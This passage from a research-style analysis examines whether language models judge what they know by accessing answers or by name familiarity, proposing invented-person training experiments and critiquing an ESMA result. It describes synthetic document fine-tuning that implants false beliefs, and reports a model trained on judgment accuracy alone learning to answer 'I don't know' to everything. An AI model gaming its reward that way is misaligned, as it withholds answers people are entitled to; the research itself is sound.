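| Broad direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 39.8 | 3.1 |

None of the four effects for the individual features was distinguishable from zero. The published features can therefore control refusals but seem to explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

The broad directions did better. In Llama, copying in the "unknown" value reproduced nearly the whole gap, while removing it barely lowered abstention. Several parts of the model may carry the same information, so adding the signal in one place could be enough to cause a refusal, while removing it there would leave other copies intact. In Gemma, removing the signal mattered more. Familiarity at ordinary strengths may therefore influence abstention, at least in Llama, but the evidence depends on the model and on whether the signal is added or removed.

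In a further test, Che and Li asked 500 questions in two versions, one with a name people commonly use ("What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?") and one with a rare alias ("What genre is BFP4F?"). The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole internal state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

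Alias pairs also offer a simple source of unfamiliar names with known answers, which are otherwise hard to find. An experimenter could keep the questions that a model answers equally well under both names and compare J. Because both versions have the same target, direct access predicts no difference in J, while cue familiarity predicts a lower J for the alias.

### Where the judgment appears in the layers

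Steering changes a signal that an experimenter has already found, whereas *causal tracing* is used to find which parts of the model affect its judgment. Fu and colleagues disrupted the internal state on the tokens for a question's subject, which disturbed the yes/no judgment. They then restored the original state one layer at a time and measured how much of the judgment came back.

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The study that introduced this tracing method found that fact recall peaks about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues infer that the judgment operates on what the model knows and is not part of recall. Their training results fit this inference, since teaching a model facts changed mostly the early and middle layers, while teaching it to judge what it knows changed mostly the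 late ones.

The late peak may come from the model preparing to say "yes" or "no". When the researchers restored the tokens separately, the question's own tokens mattered in the early and middle layers, while the late effect came from the tokens after the question, which lead into the reply. The model has to prepare its reply there whatever the question is about, so "Is Paris in France?" might produce the same late peak. Tracing such plain questions would show how much of the pattern is specific to self-knowledge. The comparison with fact recall is also loose, because the fact-recall figure comes from another study.

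Even a peak specific to self-knowledge would be consistent with all three accounts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B finish working out a name's attribute in the early to middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues' familiarity features are also strongest in the middle layers, so a model could use either the answer or the familiarity of the name by the time it forms its judgment.

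Fu and colleagues also found the late signal in Qwen2.5 14B both when the judgment was correct and when it was mistaken. They take this as a sign that the signal doesn't simply track whether the answer is right. But tracing locates where the model forms its "yes" or "no", and the model has to form one even when it is mistaken. They traced only three examples in most groups, and only one in the group where the model said "no" to a question it could answer.

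### Separating familiarity from answers in the feature itself

Ferrando and colleagues defined a known name as one whose attributes the model gets right, so their known-name features may respond to a name's familiarity or to the presence of retrievable facts. Gentler steering can't remove this ambiguity. If the features respond to the facts, turning them up imitates an available answer, and a rise in J would support direct access as much as cue familiarity.

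The remedy is to select the feature on questions that the model can't answer, so that correct answers have no part in the choice.

1. Collect familiar names with an unknown attribute, using the steps in the previous section, and unfamiliar names for which the model doesn't know the same attribute.
2. Find the feature or direction that best separates the two groups, using half of the names.
3. On the other half, and on names whose attribute the model does know, swap the feature's value between matched questions. Use only values that occur on ordinary text, and change only the name's tokens.
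4. Measure J and accuracy in separate runs. Ask plain yes/no questions under the same steering, to detect a general lean towards "no".

Suppose average J is 0.70 for familiar names and 0.30 for unfamiliar ones, and accuracy is near zero for both. If copying the familiar value into the unfamiliar names raises their J to 0.50 and accuracy doesn't change, the feature accounts for half the gap, which would be good evidence that familiarity contributes to the judgment. If J doesn't move, the feature may be the wrong one, so the experimenter should also copy the whole internal state, as Che and Li did with aliases, to check that the name's tokens can change J at all.

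To find a feature for available answers, an experimenter could reverse the selection by choosing equally familiar names, half with a known attribute and half without, and looking for features that separate the two halves. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible starting point in Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller model. A feature active just before the reply separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.73, though they didn't match the questions for familiarity.

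A language model reads from left to right, so its state at the name is the same in "Michael Jordan was born in which city?" and "Michael Jordan attended which college?" A feature read at the name therefore can't distinguish a question the model can answer from one it can't if both begin with the same name. If J differs between the two questions, the difference must come from later tokens. Putting the name first lets an experimenter separate the part of a judgment that depends only on the name from the part that depends on what the question asks.

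Asking about attributes the model does not know rules out access to the answer, but the model may still know other things about a famous person. If it does not know a player's birthplace, his name may still bring up his team, height and nickname. On Koriat's account, these fragments could raise the model's judgment that it knows the answer, even if familiarity had no effect. Names that appear often in a model's training data but about which it has learned nothing would remove this ambiguity, but they are rare in ordinary text because people seldom write a name many times without saying anything about its owner.

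## Teaching a model invented facts at known frequencies

In ordinary text, a model rarely reads a name many times without learning anything about the person, but an experimenter can create such cases. The experimenter invents people, decides how many training texts will mention each one and how many of those will state a particular fact, such as a birthplace, and then trains a model on the texts. Schwartz and Smith taught their participants about imaginary animals for the same reason. Using a model allows tighter control because the experimenter can set the number of exposures exactly and rerun the whole experiment with the names in different roles.

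### Inventing the people

An example design has 1,400 invented people, whose names follow the rules given earlier (pieces of real names, no match in a web-scale corpus, equal length in tokens). Six groups of 200 people appear in the training texts, each group in a different way, and the last 200 people never appear. The birthplaces come from a list of 200 cities, and each city is used exactly once in each group.

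A model that has learned none of these facts then scores at most about 0.5% on "Where was X born?" however it guesses, because each city is the birthplace of one person in each group of 200. Pairing names with cities at random also removes hints from spelling, so a Polish-looking surname doesn't make a Polish birthplace more likely.

The experimenter puts all 1,400 questions to the untrained model and expects no more than about 7 right answers. A closed list of specific answers helps limit accidental matches. In a test on invented events, Park and colleagues found that their untrained model scored 1.45%, which they attributed to accidental matches with correct answers that contained generic words. The experimenter should also record J for every name before training, because some invented names will sound more familiar than others. Running the experiment several times, with the names rotated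 through the groups, keeps the more familiar-sounding names from always falling in the same condition.

### Writing the texts

Repeating one sentence 32 times is a poor way to teach a model a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, had them practise questions about some of those people, and tested them on the others. When each person had a single biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered hardly any of the test questions. When each person had several biographies, with different wording and a different order of facts, the models answered most of them. A model that has only memorised a sentence may therefore fail a question about the fact in it, leading the experimenter to conclude wrongly that eight exposures teach nothing.

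*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a method for producing varied texts. It uses synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on generated documents that treat a false fact as true. One language model writes a background account of a world in which the fact holds. A second model writes the documents, combining 18 document types with six registers (from encyclopedic to casual), three lengths and four ways of introducing the fact, such as stating it outright or mentioning it in passing. A final pass removes hedging and allusions to the truth, and a program then drops documents containing phrases that reveal they are synthetic.

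The frequency experiment needs shorter texts and more than one kind of them.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| States the fact | Teodor Valmick, who was born in Trieste, retired last spring. |
| Name-only mention | Teodor Valmick signed for the parcel at noon. |
| Names the attribute but gives no value | The form had a box for Teodor Valmick's birthplace. |

Name-only mentions are the hardest to write. A language model asked for a paragraph about Teodor Valmick will probably give him a job, an age and a home town, and on Koriat's account those details could raise a later judgment even if familiarity has no effect. It is safer to write a few hundred dull sentences and reuse each one for many names, so that no sentence contains anything distinctive about one person. A program should search the name-only texts for all 200 cities and for words such as "native" and "hometown".

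Training should cover every token of each text, including the name, so that each mention gives the model some practice predicting "Teodor Valmick" as well as "Trieste". Fu and colleagues trained only on the answer tokens, which left it unclear whether the questions had become more familiar to the model.

### Two arms and an impossible cell

In the earlier table of familiar and unfamiliar names, the most awkward cell held unfamiliar names with known answers. Training can't fill it completely, because nobody can teach a model where Teodor Valmick was born without showing it his name. If the model has read his birthplace eight times, it has read his name at least eight times.

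The experimenter can avoid this problem by varying one quantity at a time instead of filling all four cells. In the first arm, the model reads each name in 32 texts, and the experimenter varies how many of them state the birthplace. In the second arm, eight texts state each person's birthplace, and the experimenter varies how many other texts mention the name.

| Arm | Texts stating the birthplace | Name-only texts | Total mentions of the name |
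|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| One | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| One and two | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| One | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Two | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Two | 8 | 120 | 128 |

One group serves in both arms, so six groups are enough. Every city appears 58 times in the training texts, so no city is a better guess than another.

The accounts make different predictions about J in the two arms.

| Account | Arm one: more statements, same number of mentions | Arm two: more mentions, same number of statements |
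|---|---|---|
| Direct access | J rises with accuracy | J stays the same if accuracy does |
| Cue familiarity | J stays the same | J rises |
| Koriat's accessibility | J rises as the model's answers settle on a city | J stays the same unless the extra mentions bring more to mind |

The cleanest comparison in the design uses people whose birthplace no text ever states. The model reads 200 of these names 32 times and another 200 not at all. It can't know any of these birthplaces, and its accuracy should be 0.5% in both groups, so the groups differ only in how often it has read the names. If J is higher for the first group, a direct-access account can't explain the difference. The experimenter still has to check the model's answers, because a model that has read thousands of sentences about birthplaces will probably name some city for anybody. *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (Zucchet,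 Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on invented people began to hallucinate at the same time as they acquired knowledge. If the model names the same city every time for the 32-mention names but varies its answers for the unseen ones, Koriat's account could explain the higher J as well as familiarity can.

### Keeping the rest equal

Arm two depends on accuracy staying level as name-only mentions increase, but accuracy could plausibly rise or fall. Extra exposure to a name might make it easier for the model to attach a fact to it, while 120 texts in which other things follow the name might weaken its link to the birthplace.

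As with priming, a rise in J that only matches a rise in accuracy would not be evidence that familiarity affects J. The best remedy is to check accuracy in a pilot run. If it rises with name-only mentions, the experimenter can lower the number of statements in the 128-mention group until its accuracy matches that of the other two groups in the arm.

If the texts are shuffled, the model will tend to have seen the more frequent names more recently. The six groups need 52,800 texts in all. In a random order, the model reads a name with 128 mentions for the last time about 400 texts before the end of training, on average, but a name with 8 mentions about 5,900 texts before the end. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented passages into a model's continuing training and found that each exposure raised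 the probability of the fact a little, but that the model then gradually lost the gain. Following the invented texts with 50,000 ordinary ones would change the two gaps to about 50,400 and 55,900, which are close enough to ignore. The model would forget some facts during this stage, so the pilot run should include it.

Two checks come after training and before any judgments.

- **Did the names become more familiar?** The perplexity of the name should fall from 0 to 8 to 32 to 128 mentions. It should be about equal in the four groups of arm one, which all have 32 mentions. If it doesn't fall between 32 and 128, the top of arm two is not testing anything.
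- **Did the model learn the facts?** The questions should use wordings that appear in no training text, such as "Which city is Teodor Valmick originally from?", with many sampled answers to each. Good scores on the training wording and poor scores on new ones mean that the model has memorised sentences.

Two hundred people per group should be enough to detect a moderate effect. If J varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 0.025, and the experiment would detect a true difference of 0.07 about 80% of the time. The related words in Fu and colleagues' prompts raised J by 0.075, so detecting a much smaller effect would need larger groups. Differences between training runs add further variation, which is another reason to repeat the experiment with the names rotated.

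### Familiar questions as well as familiar names

Arm one doesn't rule out the cue-familiarity account. A text that states a birthplace puts the name next to words about being born, which a name-only mention doesn't do. If J rises with the number of statements, that may be because the whole question, "Where was Teodor Valmick born?", has become more familiar, whether or not the model can produce "Trieste".

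The third kind of text closes most of this gap. Each person has two attributes, a birthplace and a college. For half of the people, eight texts state the birthplace, and eight others mention the college without naming it ("The form asked which college Teodor Valmick had attended"). For the other half, the two attributes are swapped. The experimenter then asks the model to judge whether it knows each person's birthplace and college.

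This repeats the earlier comparison of players' birthplaces and colleges, but the model has read each name next to both attributes equally often, which can't be guaranteed with real names. If J is still higher for the attribute whose value the model learned, the difference must come from the value. Direct access would explain that, and so would Koriat's account if a city came to mind for one question and nothing in particular for the other.

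The texts without a value should not suggest that nobody knows it. A sentence such as "Valmick left the box for his birthplace blank" could teach the model that the question has no answer, and J would then be low for a reason unrelated to access.

A variant uses famous people instead of invented ones. The experimenter teaches the model an invented fact about a celebrity in eight statements, then compares J for that fact with J for a fact about an invented person, also taught in eight statements. The difference in familiarity is much larger than 120 sentences can produce, but the comparison is less controlled. The model may already have stored a value for the attribute, as with "The place of birth of Harriet Tubman is Barnstable", one of the false claims on which Sutradhar and Roger tested their models. Choosing an attribute that the model doesn't know avoids this conflict, but the model has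 still learned other things about the celebrity, which on Koriat's account would count as material that comes to mind.

### Getting a judgment from the trained model

The training texts should contain no yes/no questions about the invented people and no statements about what anyone knows about them. The model then has to use whatever ability it already had to judge whether it knows the facts it has just learned.

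That ability may be weak to begin with, or fine-tuning may damage it. Fine-tuning on facts lowered the AUROC of six of the seven models in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The experimenter should therefore collect judgments on 1,000 ordinary trivia questions before and after teaching the invented facts. If discrimination on the trivia questions collapses, a flat J for the invented people is not evidence against any account. Model size also matters. In Park and colleagues' tests on trivia, the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B had a type 2 d′ of only 0.20, while the 14B version reached 0.90.

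The alternative is to train the model to judge itself on real questions and test whether the skill carries over to invented facts. Park and colleagues did this with a method they call Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment, or ESMA. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights by tracing an error back through a single reply. A model's answer and its judgment come from two separate prompts, and there is no path by which an error in one can correct the other. ESMA avoids the problem by treating the model as a whole:

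1. Make 32 copies of the model and add a little random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Give each copy 256 questions from TriviaQA, and ask it in separate prompts for the answer and for whether it knows the answer.
3. Score each copy. A right answer earns a point, and so does a judgment that matches the outcome.
4. Move the original weights towards the noise of the copies that scored well and away from the noise of those that scored badly.
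5. Repeat 750 times.

A copy that answers correctly and says "yes" gets 2 points, and one that answers wrongly and says "yes" gets none. The score has to reward correct answers as well as accurate judgments. When Park and colleagues rewarded only accurate judgments, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question, which made "no" the right judgment every time. They had to lower the learning rate to prevent this.

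On TriviaQA, ESMA raised the 1.5B model's d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. Fine-tuning the model directly on correct yes/no replies reached 0.40, and two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 0.31 and 0.70. R-Tuning, which trains a model to abstain on questions outside its knowledge, did very well on its own measure but lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24, which means the model said "yes" more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

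The gains from ESMA also carried over to three other sets of trivia questions, with d′ rising from 0.30 to 1.12 on the best of them and from 0.39 to 0.66 on the weakest. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model isn't just judging by topic. But the transfer does little to rule out familiarity, because a model that had learned to say "yes" to famous names would do better on all three sets.

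### Park and colleagues' test on invented events

Park and colleagues recognised this and tried to rule out familiarity by using *FictionalQA*, a dataset that Kirchenbauer and colleagues released in 2025. It contains synthetic web-style documents, and questions and answers about events that never happened. No name in it can be familiar from the model's earlier training.

They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half the question-answer pairs for ten passes. They then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA questions, so the model was never trained to judge its knowledge of the invented facts.

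| Stage | Accuracy on the fictions | Raw agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning the fictions | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
| After ESMA on TriviaQA | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

In the middle row, the model had learned about half of the answers, but its judgments separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Park and colleagues emphasise the last row, and conclude that ESMA links the model's reports to newly acquired knowledge, "independent of the cue-familiarity heuristic".

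Using invented events removes the familiarity that the model had before the experiment, but training on the question-answer pairs creates new familiarity. After ten passes, the model has read each trained question ten times and has never read the others. The trained questions are also the ones whose answers it learned, so the experiment again confounds familiarity with knowledge.

How much this matters depends on which questions Park and colleagues scored, which they don't specify. The accuracy of about 51% hints that they scored all the questions together. A model that had learned the trained half perfectly and got about 3% of the rest right would score 51.64%, which is a natural result of ten passes over short question-answer pairs. They may instead have scored only the trained questions, and the model may have learned half of them, but then it would be a coincidence that the accuracy nearly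 matches the share of pairs used in training.

When trained and untrained questions are scored jointly, a model can do almost as well by recognising a question as by knowing its answer. Suppose a model trained on 500 of 1,000 questions and gets all of those right and all of the others wrong. If it can't tell which answers it knows and has only a vague sense of having read some questions before, it might say "yes" to 63% of the trained questions and 37% of the untrained ones. Its d′ would then be 0.66, almost exactly the published figure. A model that could tell clearly which questions it had read would score far higher. If Park and colleagues scored only the trained questions, this objection is much weaker, because the model had read them all equally often.

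### Almost every judgment may have been "no"

The published agreement raises a separate doubt, whichever questions were scored. After ESMA, the model got 51.09% of the questions right, so replying "no" to every question would match the outcome 48.91% of the time. The reported agreement is almost the same, at 48.97%.

A d′ of 0.65 can go with agreement that low only if "yes" is extremely rare. If the model had said "yes" to about half of the questions, the same d′ would have given agreement of about 63%. Working backwards from the three published figures for a round 10,000 questions:

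- The model gets 5,109 right and says "yes" to 6 or 7 of those.
- It gets 4,891 wrong and says "yes" to 1 of those at most.
- Its hit rate is about 0.13% and its false-alarm rate about 0.01%, and the z-scores of those two rates differ by 0.65.

One more "yes" to a wrong answer would lower d′ to about 0.4. Any reasonable confidence interval around the result would include 0.20, the value before ESMA. Park and colleagues report the share of "yes" replies for their trivia tests but not for this test. They could settle the matter by publishing it, along with the average J and the AUROC.

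If the arithmetic is right, the result supports a different conclusion from the one Park and colleagues suggest. After the same training, the 1.5B model said "yes" to 38% of TriviaQA questions and answered 42% correctly. On the fictions, it answered 51% correctly but almost never said "yes". Names the model has read ten times are much less familiar to it than those in trivia questions, and a model that says "no" to unfamiliar names would behave this way even when it knew the answers. Direct access does not easily explain why a model would say "no" to thousands of questions it can answer. Other explanations are possible. For instance, ESMA may have made the model cautious about any question unlike those in TriviaQA.

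To make this a fair test, the experimenters would need to add a third group of questions, which the model reads ten times without the answers. Direct access predicts a higher J for questions with learned answers than for this group, while cue familiarity predicts the same J for both and a lower J for questions the model has never read. The experimenters should compute d′ within each group. Because d′ needs both right and wrong answers, they should stop teaching the fictions when the model knows about half the answers in the trained group. Alternatively, they could train the model on the dataset's documents instead of its questions, so that no question has appeared in training.

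Training with ESMA lowered accuracy on the newly learned facts only from 51.64% to 51.09%. When Park and colleagues used PPO or GRPO at the same point, accuracy on these facts dropped to nearly zero before the judgments improved. Anyone who teaches a model invented facts and then trains its judgment therefore has to check that it still knows the facts.

### Training on fiction makes other fiction look real

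A more general objection is that teaching a model invented facts may change how it treats all invented names, including those meant as controls. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then asked about other names in the form "Is the Ondari River real or fictional? It is", and divided the probability of "real" by the summed probabilities of "real" and "fictional", a score calculated in the same way as J.

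| Names | Untrained model | Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Real (Irrawaddy River) | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Invented, absent from training (Ondari River) | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Famous fiction (Hogwarts) | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The trained models still accepted real names, but they also became much more likely to accept names that no text had ever mentioned. The gap between real and invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620. There were only 24 names of each kind, but the 95% intervals for the two gaps don't overlap.

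This is a problem for any experiment that compares a trained model with an untrained one. If J for an invented name goes from 0.10 to 0.40 after training, some or all of the rise may come from a general loosening rather than from the 32 times the model read that name. The 200 names that never appear in training serve as a control. Any general loosening raises J for them too, so the experimenter can compare the groups within the trained model. Since J can't go above 1, a large general rise would shrink the differences between groups, so log-odds, log(J / (1 − J)), are a better measure to compare than J itself.

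The effect could also be stronger for names the model has read more often, in which case comparing groups wouldn't remove it. A model might say that it knows where Teodor Valmick was born because it has come to believe he exists. Asking "real or fictional?" about all 1,400 people would show how closely J follows the model's belief that they exist. That belief is arguably part of what familiarity means, so a close match would not count against the cue-familiarity account, but it would help explain how familiarity works.

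Sutradhar and Roger's main remedy puts each false fact in a tag in the prompt during training. It kept the score for unseen invented names down to 0.116, but it doesn't fit this experiment because they designed it so that the model believes a fact only when the tag is there. A knowledge judgment has to concern facts that the model remembers without help from the prompt. Their practice of mixing in ordinary instructions with replies from the original model may still be worth borrowing. They did this because training on documents alone made their model act on false facts when the prompt contained none. Nobody has tested whether such a mixture also protects a model's judgment of which names are real.

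It is hard to guess how far the damage would extend to the two-arm design. That design uses 52,800 texts, more than five times as many as each of those 25 models was trained on, but they cover 1,200 people, with at most 128 texts about each.

### Real facts the model happens not to know

Instead of inventing facts, an experimenter could teach a model real facts that it has shown no sign of knowing, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Real facts come with realistic names and plausible answers, and teaching them doesn't fill the model with falsehoods. But the experimenter can't tell how often the model had met those names before, and has to judge whether it knows a fact from a sample of its answers, which can miss a fact that the model has stored but rarely produces. This is a serious drawback for studying access.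 With an invented person, the experimenter can be certain that the model hasn't stored a birthplace before being taught one.

In their experiments, the model learned new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew, and the more new facts it had learned, the more it hallucinated on other questions. Invented facts could have the same effect, which is a reason to keep their number small relative to the ordinary text in the training mixture and to measure accuracy on real trivia before and after training.

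The model also learns the invented facts differently from real ones. It meets a real person's name in thousands of documents throughout training, mixed in with everything else it learns, while Teodor Valmick appears only 32 times, in a short period at the end. If familiarity has an effect only after thousands of mentions, that effect would not appear in this experiment, and J might stay flat for that reason alone. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues' method, inserting passages during a model's original training, is closer to how models learn about real people. But it requires a model whose developers have published intermediate versions and the training text, and it takes far more computing than fine-tuning. It would be reasonable to run the two arms by fine-tuning first, and to use Chang's method only if the comparison between names with 32 mentions and names with none gives a clear result.

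## Deciding which account the results favour

Each of these experiments measures J and accuracy before and after a change. Which account the results favour depends on what the change was, because under each account J can move in some experiments but not in others.

### What each account predicts

| Change | Direct access | Cue familiarity | Koriat's accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words added before the question, accuracy unchanged | J stays the same | J rises | J rises only if the words bring more answers to mind |
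| Answer made easier to reach, question unchanged | J rises on the questions the model can now answer | J stays the same | J rises if the model had no favourite answer before, but not if the right answer replaces an equally consistent wrong one |
| Name-only mentions added in training | J stays the same | J rises | J stays the same unless the mentions bring more to mind |
| One wrong answer taught repeatedly, compared with as many name-only mentions | J is the same for both | J is the same for both | J is higher for the wrong answer |
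| Familiarity feature turned up, accuracy unchanged | J stays the same | J rises | J rises only if the model's answers become more numerous or more consistent |

None of these changes separates all three accounts. A rise in J after name-only mentions is evidence against direct access, but the experimenter has to read the model's answers to choose between the other two. Teaching the right answer tests cue familiarity best. Teaching a wrong one tests Koriat's account, but can't distinguish it from a monitor that responds to any strongly stored answer, true or false.

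Most of the experiments described so far fit somewhere in the table. In people, priming the cue raised judgments but not recall, while making the target easier to recall raised recall but not judgments. Wrong letters raised judgments much as right ones did. In Fu and colleagues' model, related words raised both J and accuracy, and J rose as wrong answers became more consistent. Teaching the model 5,000 answers did not make it say "yes" more often on those questions than on others. Steering familiarity features changed how often models refused, but the steering studies didn't record J and accuracy side by side. Park and colleagues came closest to varying exposure in training, but their invented facts and the questions about them became familiar together.

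### Four cells with invented data

To test whether the effect of familiarity depends on knowledge, an experimenter has to vary both in every combination, not one at a time. Suppose a model learns about 800 invented people in four groups of 200. Each name appears in either 8 texts ("few") or 128 ("many"). For half of the people in each of these sets, eight of the texts state the birthplace ("taught"), and for the other half none do ("untaught"). The model then judges whether it can say where each person was born, and separately tries to answer.

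All the numbers below are made up. Accuracy is the same in the three patterns, and only J differs.

| | Few, untaught | Many, untaught | Few, taught | Many, taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| J, pattern A | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| J, pattern B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| J, pattern C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The *fact effect* is the rise in J from untaught to taught, averaged over few and many mentions. In pattern A it is

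[(0.78 − 0.15) + (0.80 − 0.17)] / 2 = 0.63

The *name effect* is the rise from few to many mentions, averaged over untaught and taught:

[(0.17 − 0.15) + (0.80 − 0.78)] / 2 = 0.02

The *interaction* is the fact effect with many mentions minus the fact effect with few. In pattern C it is (0.80 − 0.30) − (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.45.

| | Fact effect | Name effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.765 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
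| J, pattern A | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| J, pattern B | 0.045 | 0.495 | −0.01 |
| J, pattern C | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

Direct access predicts Pattern A. Koriat's account predicts roughly the same pattern, because a model that gets a birthplace right 80% of the time usually names the same city, while its guesses about the people it wasn't taught about are probably scattered.

Cue familiarity predicts pattern B. The clearest evidence is the few/taught cell, where the model usually answers correctly but J is only 0.25. Koriat's account can't easily explain such a low J when the model reliably retrieves an answer. High J in the many/untaught cell would be weaker evidence on its own, because the model might just have settled on one wrong city for each frequently mentioned person.

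In pattern C, learning the fact adds 0.05 to J when the name is rare and 0.50 when it is common. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's result, in which the number of candidate answers mattered mainly when the subject was familiar. The comparison is limited because they varied how many candidates a category offered, and hardly any of their participants knew the answers, whereas here the model has learned the right one. Still, if pattern C turned up, the natural reading would be that a familiar name triggers a search and the result of that search then determines the judgment.

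An interaction can also be an artifact of the scale used to measure J. If the same four cells, in the same order, had J values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.62, the fact would add 0.20 for rare names and 0.32 for common ones, which looks like a weaker pattern C. In log-odds, it would add 1.35 and 1.34, so the two influences are additive, and the gap appears only because J is compressed near 0. Pattern C is still an interaction in log-odds, where the fact adds 0.35 for rare names and 2.23 for common ones. An experimenter should accept an interaction only if it appears on both scales.

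### A regression on individual people

Averages hide what happens inside a cell. An accuracy of 0.80 could mean that the model knows 160 of the 200 birthplaces perfectly and the other 40 not at all, or that it gets each of them right four times in five. A regression across individual people uses this information:

J = a + b·M + c·A + d·M·A + error

M is 0 for a person with few mentions and 1 for a person with many. A is the share of the model's sampled answers about that person that are right. The coefficient b is how much higher J is for people with many mentions when A is 0, c is how much J rises with A for people with few mentions, and d is how much steeper that rise is for people with many.

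If J follows accuracy within cells at the same rate as between them, the coefficients can be worked out from the cell averages. For pattern C:

- With few mentions, J rises by 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 while accuracy rises by 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, so c = 0.05 / 0.76 = 0.066.
- The starting value is a = 0.15 − 0.066 × 0.04 = 0.147.
- With many mentions, the slope is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.82 − 0.05) = 0.649, and the starting value is 0.30 − 0.649 × 0.05 = 0.268.
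- So b = 0.268 − 0.147, or about 0.12, and d = 0.649 − 0.066, or about 0.58.

| Pattern | a (starting value) | b (mentions) | c (accuracy) | d (mentions × accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

In pattern A, the name effect shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01. The extra mentions raised accuracy by one or two points, and J follows accuracy closely, so part of the name effect came from the model knowing slightly more. With more than two levels of exposure, M should be the logarithm of the number of mentions. Going from 8 to 128 mentions is four doublings, so pattern B is a rise of 0.125 per doubling.

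The assumption about cells should be tested, because it can fail. Suppose J is 0.78 for every rarely mentioned person in the taught group, including those whose birthplace the model never gets right. The averages would still look like pattern A, but J would depend on whether the model had read a sentence about the person's birthplace, not on whether it can produce the city. To detect this, the experimenter can add a term for "taught" to the regression, so that the estimate of c comes from differences between people in the same cell. Fu and colleagues' edit of 200 facts allows this kind of comparison, and J barely separated the facts the model had picked up from those it hadn't.

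This requires measuring accuracy precisely. Suppose the true accuracy for taught people averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between people. If the experimenter samples one answer per person, chance accounts for three-quarters of the variance in A, and the estimated slope within a cell falls to a quarter of its true size. With 32 answers per person, the estimated slope is about 91% of its true size. Sampling too few answers therefore makes the regression underestimate the effect of access to the answer and attribute some of that effect to variables correlated with accuracy, such as having been taught.

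The 800 people also all come from one training run. Koriat and Levy-Sadot analysed their data twice, first with participants and then with questions as the source of chance variation, and the interaction in their first experiment held in both analyses. The equivalent for a model is to treat people and training runs as separate sources of variation, which requires several runs.

### Results that look like evidence and aren't

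Suppose training makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, and that this adds 0.15 to every J in pattern A. The cells become 0.30, 0.32, 0.93 and 0.95, and the shift cancels out of the fact and name effects. But an experimenter who had only the many/untaught group, and compared it with the untrained model's J of 0.15 for those names, would see a rise of 0.17 with no gain in knowledge. They would report a name effect more than eight times the real one of 0.02. A shift in bias raises J everywhere, so it would also show up in the two-arm design's control, the names that no text mentions.

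A change that affects accuracy isn't a clean test, but it may still be usable because the experimenter can estimate how much of the rise in J the extra accuracy explains. In pattern A, each point of accuracy corresponds to 0.83 of a point of J. If the slope were near 1, the extra accuracy would explain almost all of the rise in J after Fu and colleagues' related words. Extra accuracy can't explain the rise after their incorrect sentences at any slope, because those sentences didn't raise accuracy.

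Null results need more care than they usually get. With 200 people per cell and a standard deviation of 0.25 in J, the name effect in pattern A has a standard error of about 0.018, so its 95% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.055. This doesn't show that name mentions had no effect. The experimenter can say that the effect is less than a tenth of the fact effect, but only if they chose that threshold beforehand. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.01 would take about 2,400 people per cell. Interactions are harder to detect because their standard error is twice as large, so this design would often miss one smaller than 0.10.

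A null result is also uninformative if the model's judgments carry no information. Fu and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, to judge their own knowledge after a factual update. The models answered 63.5% and 70.1% of the test questions correctly, but the AUROC of their judgments stayed at exactly 0.500. In such a model, J would not respond to familiarity, new facts or anything else. The earlier checks on ordinary trivia questions and on the perplexity of the names therefore have to come before any claim of a null effect.

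### A silent attempt to answer

Pattern A could arise if the model starts to answer and judges how the attempt is going, as in Koriat's account, in the common case where what comes to mind is mostly right. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the model checks whether the answer is stored.

A model's written attempt at a problem is easy to spot. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve problems before attempting them. On mathematics, the reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding what to say, then reported whether they had succeeded. Switching off hidden reasoning and limiting the reply to one word prevents this.

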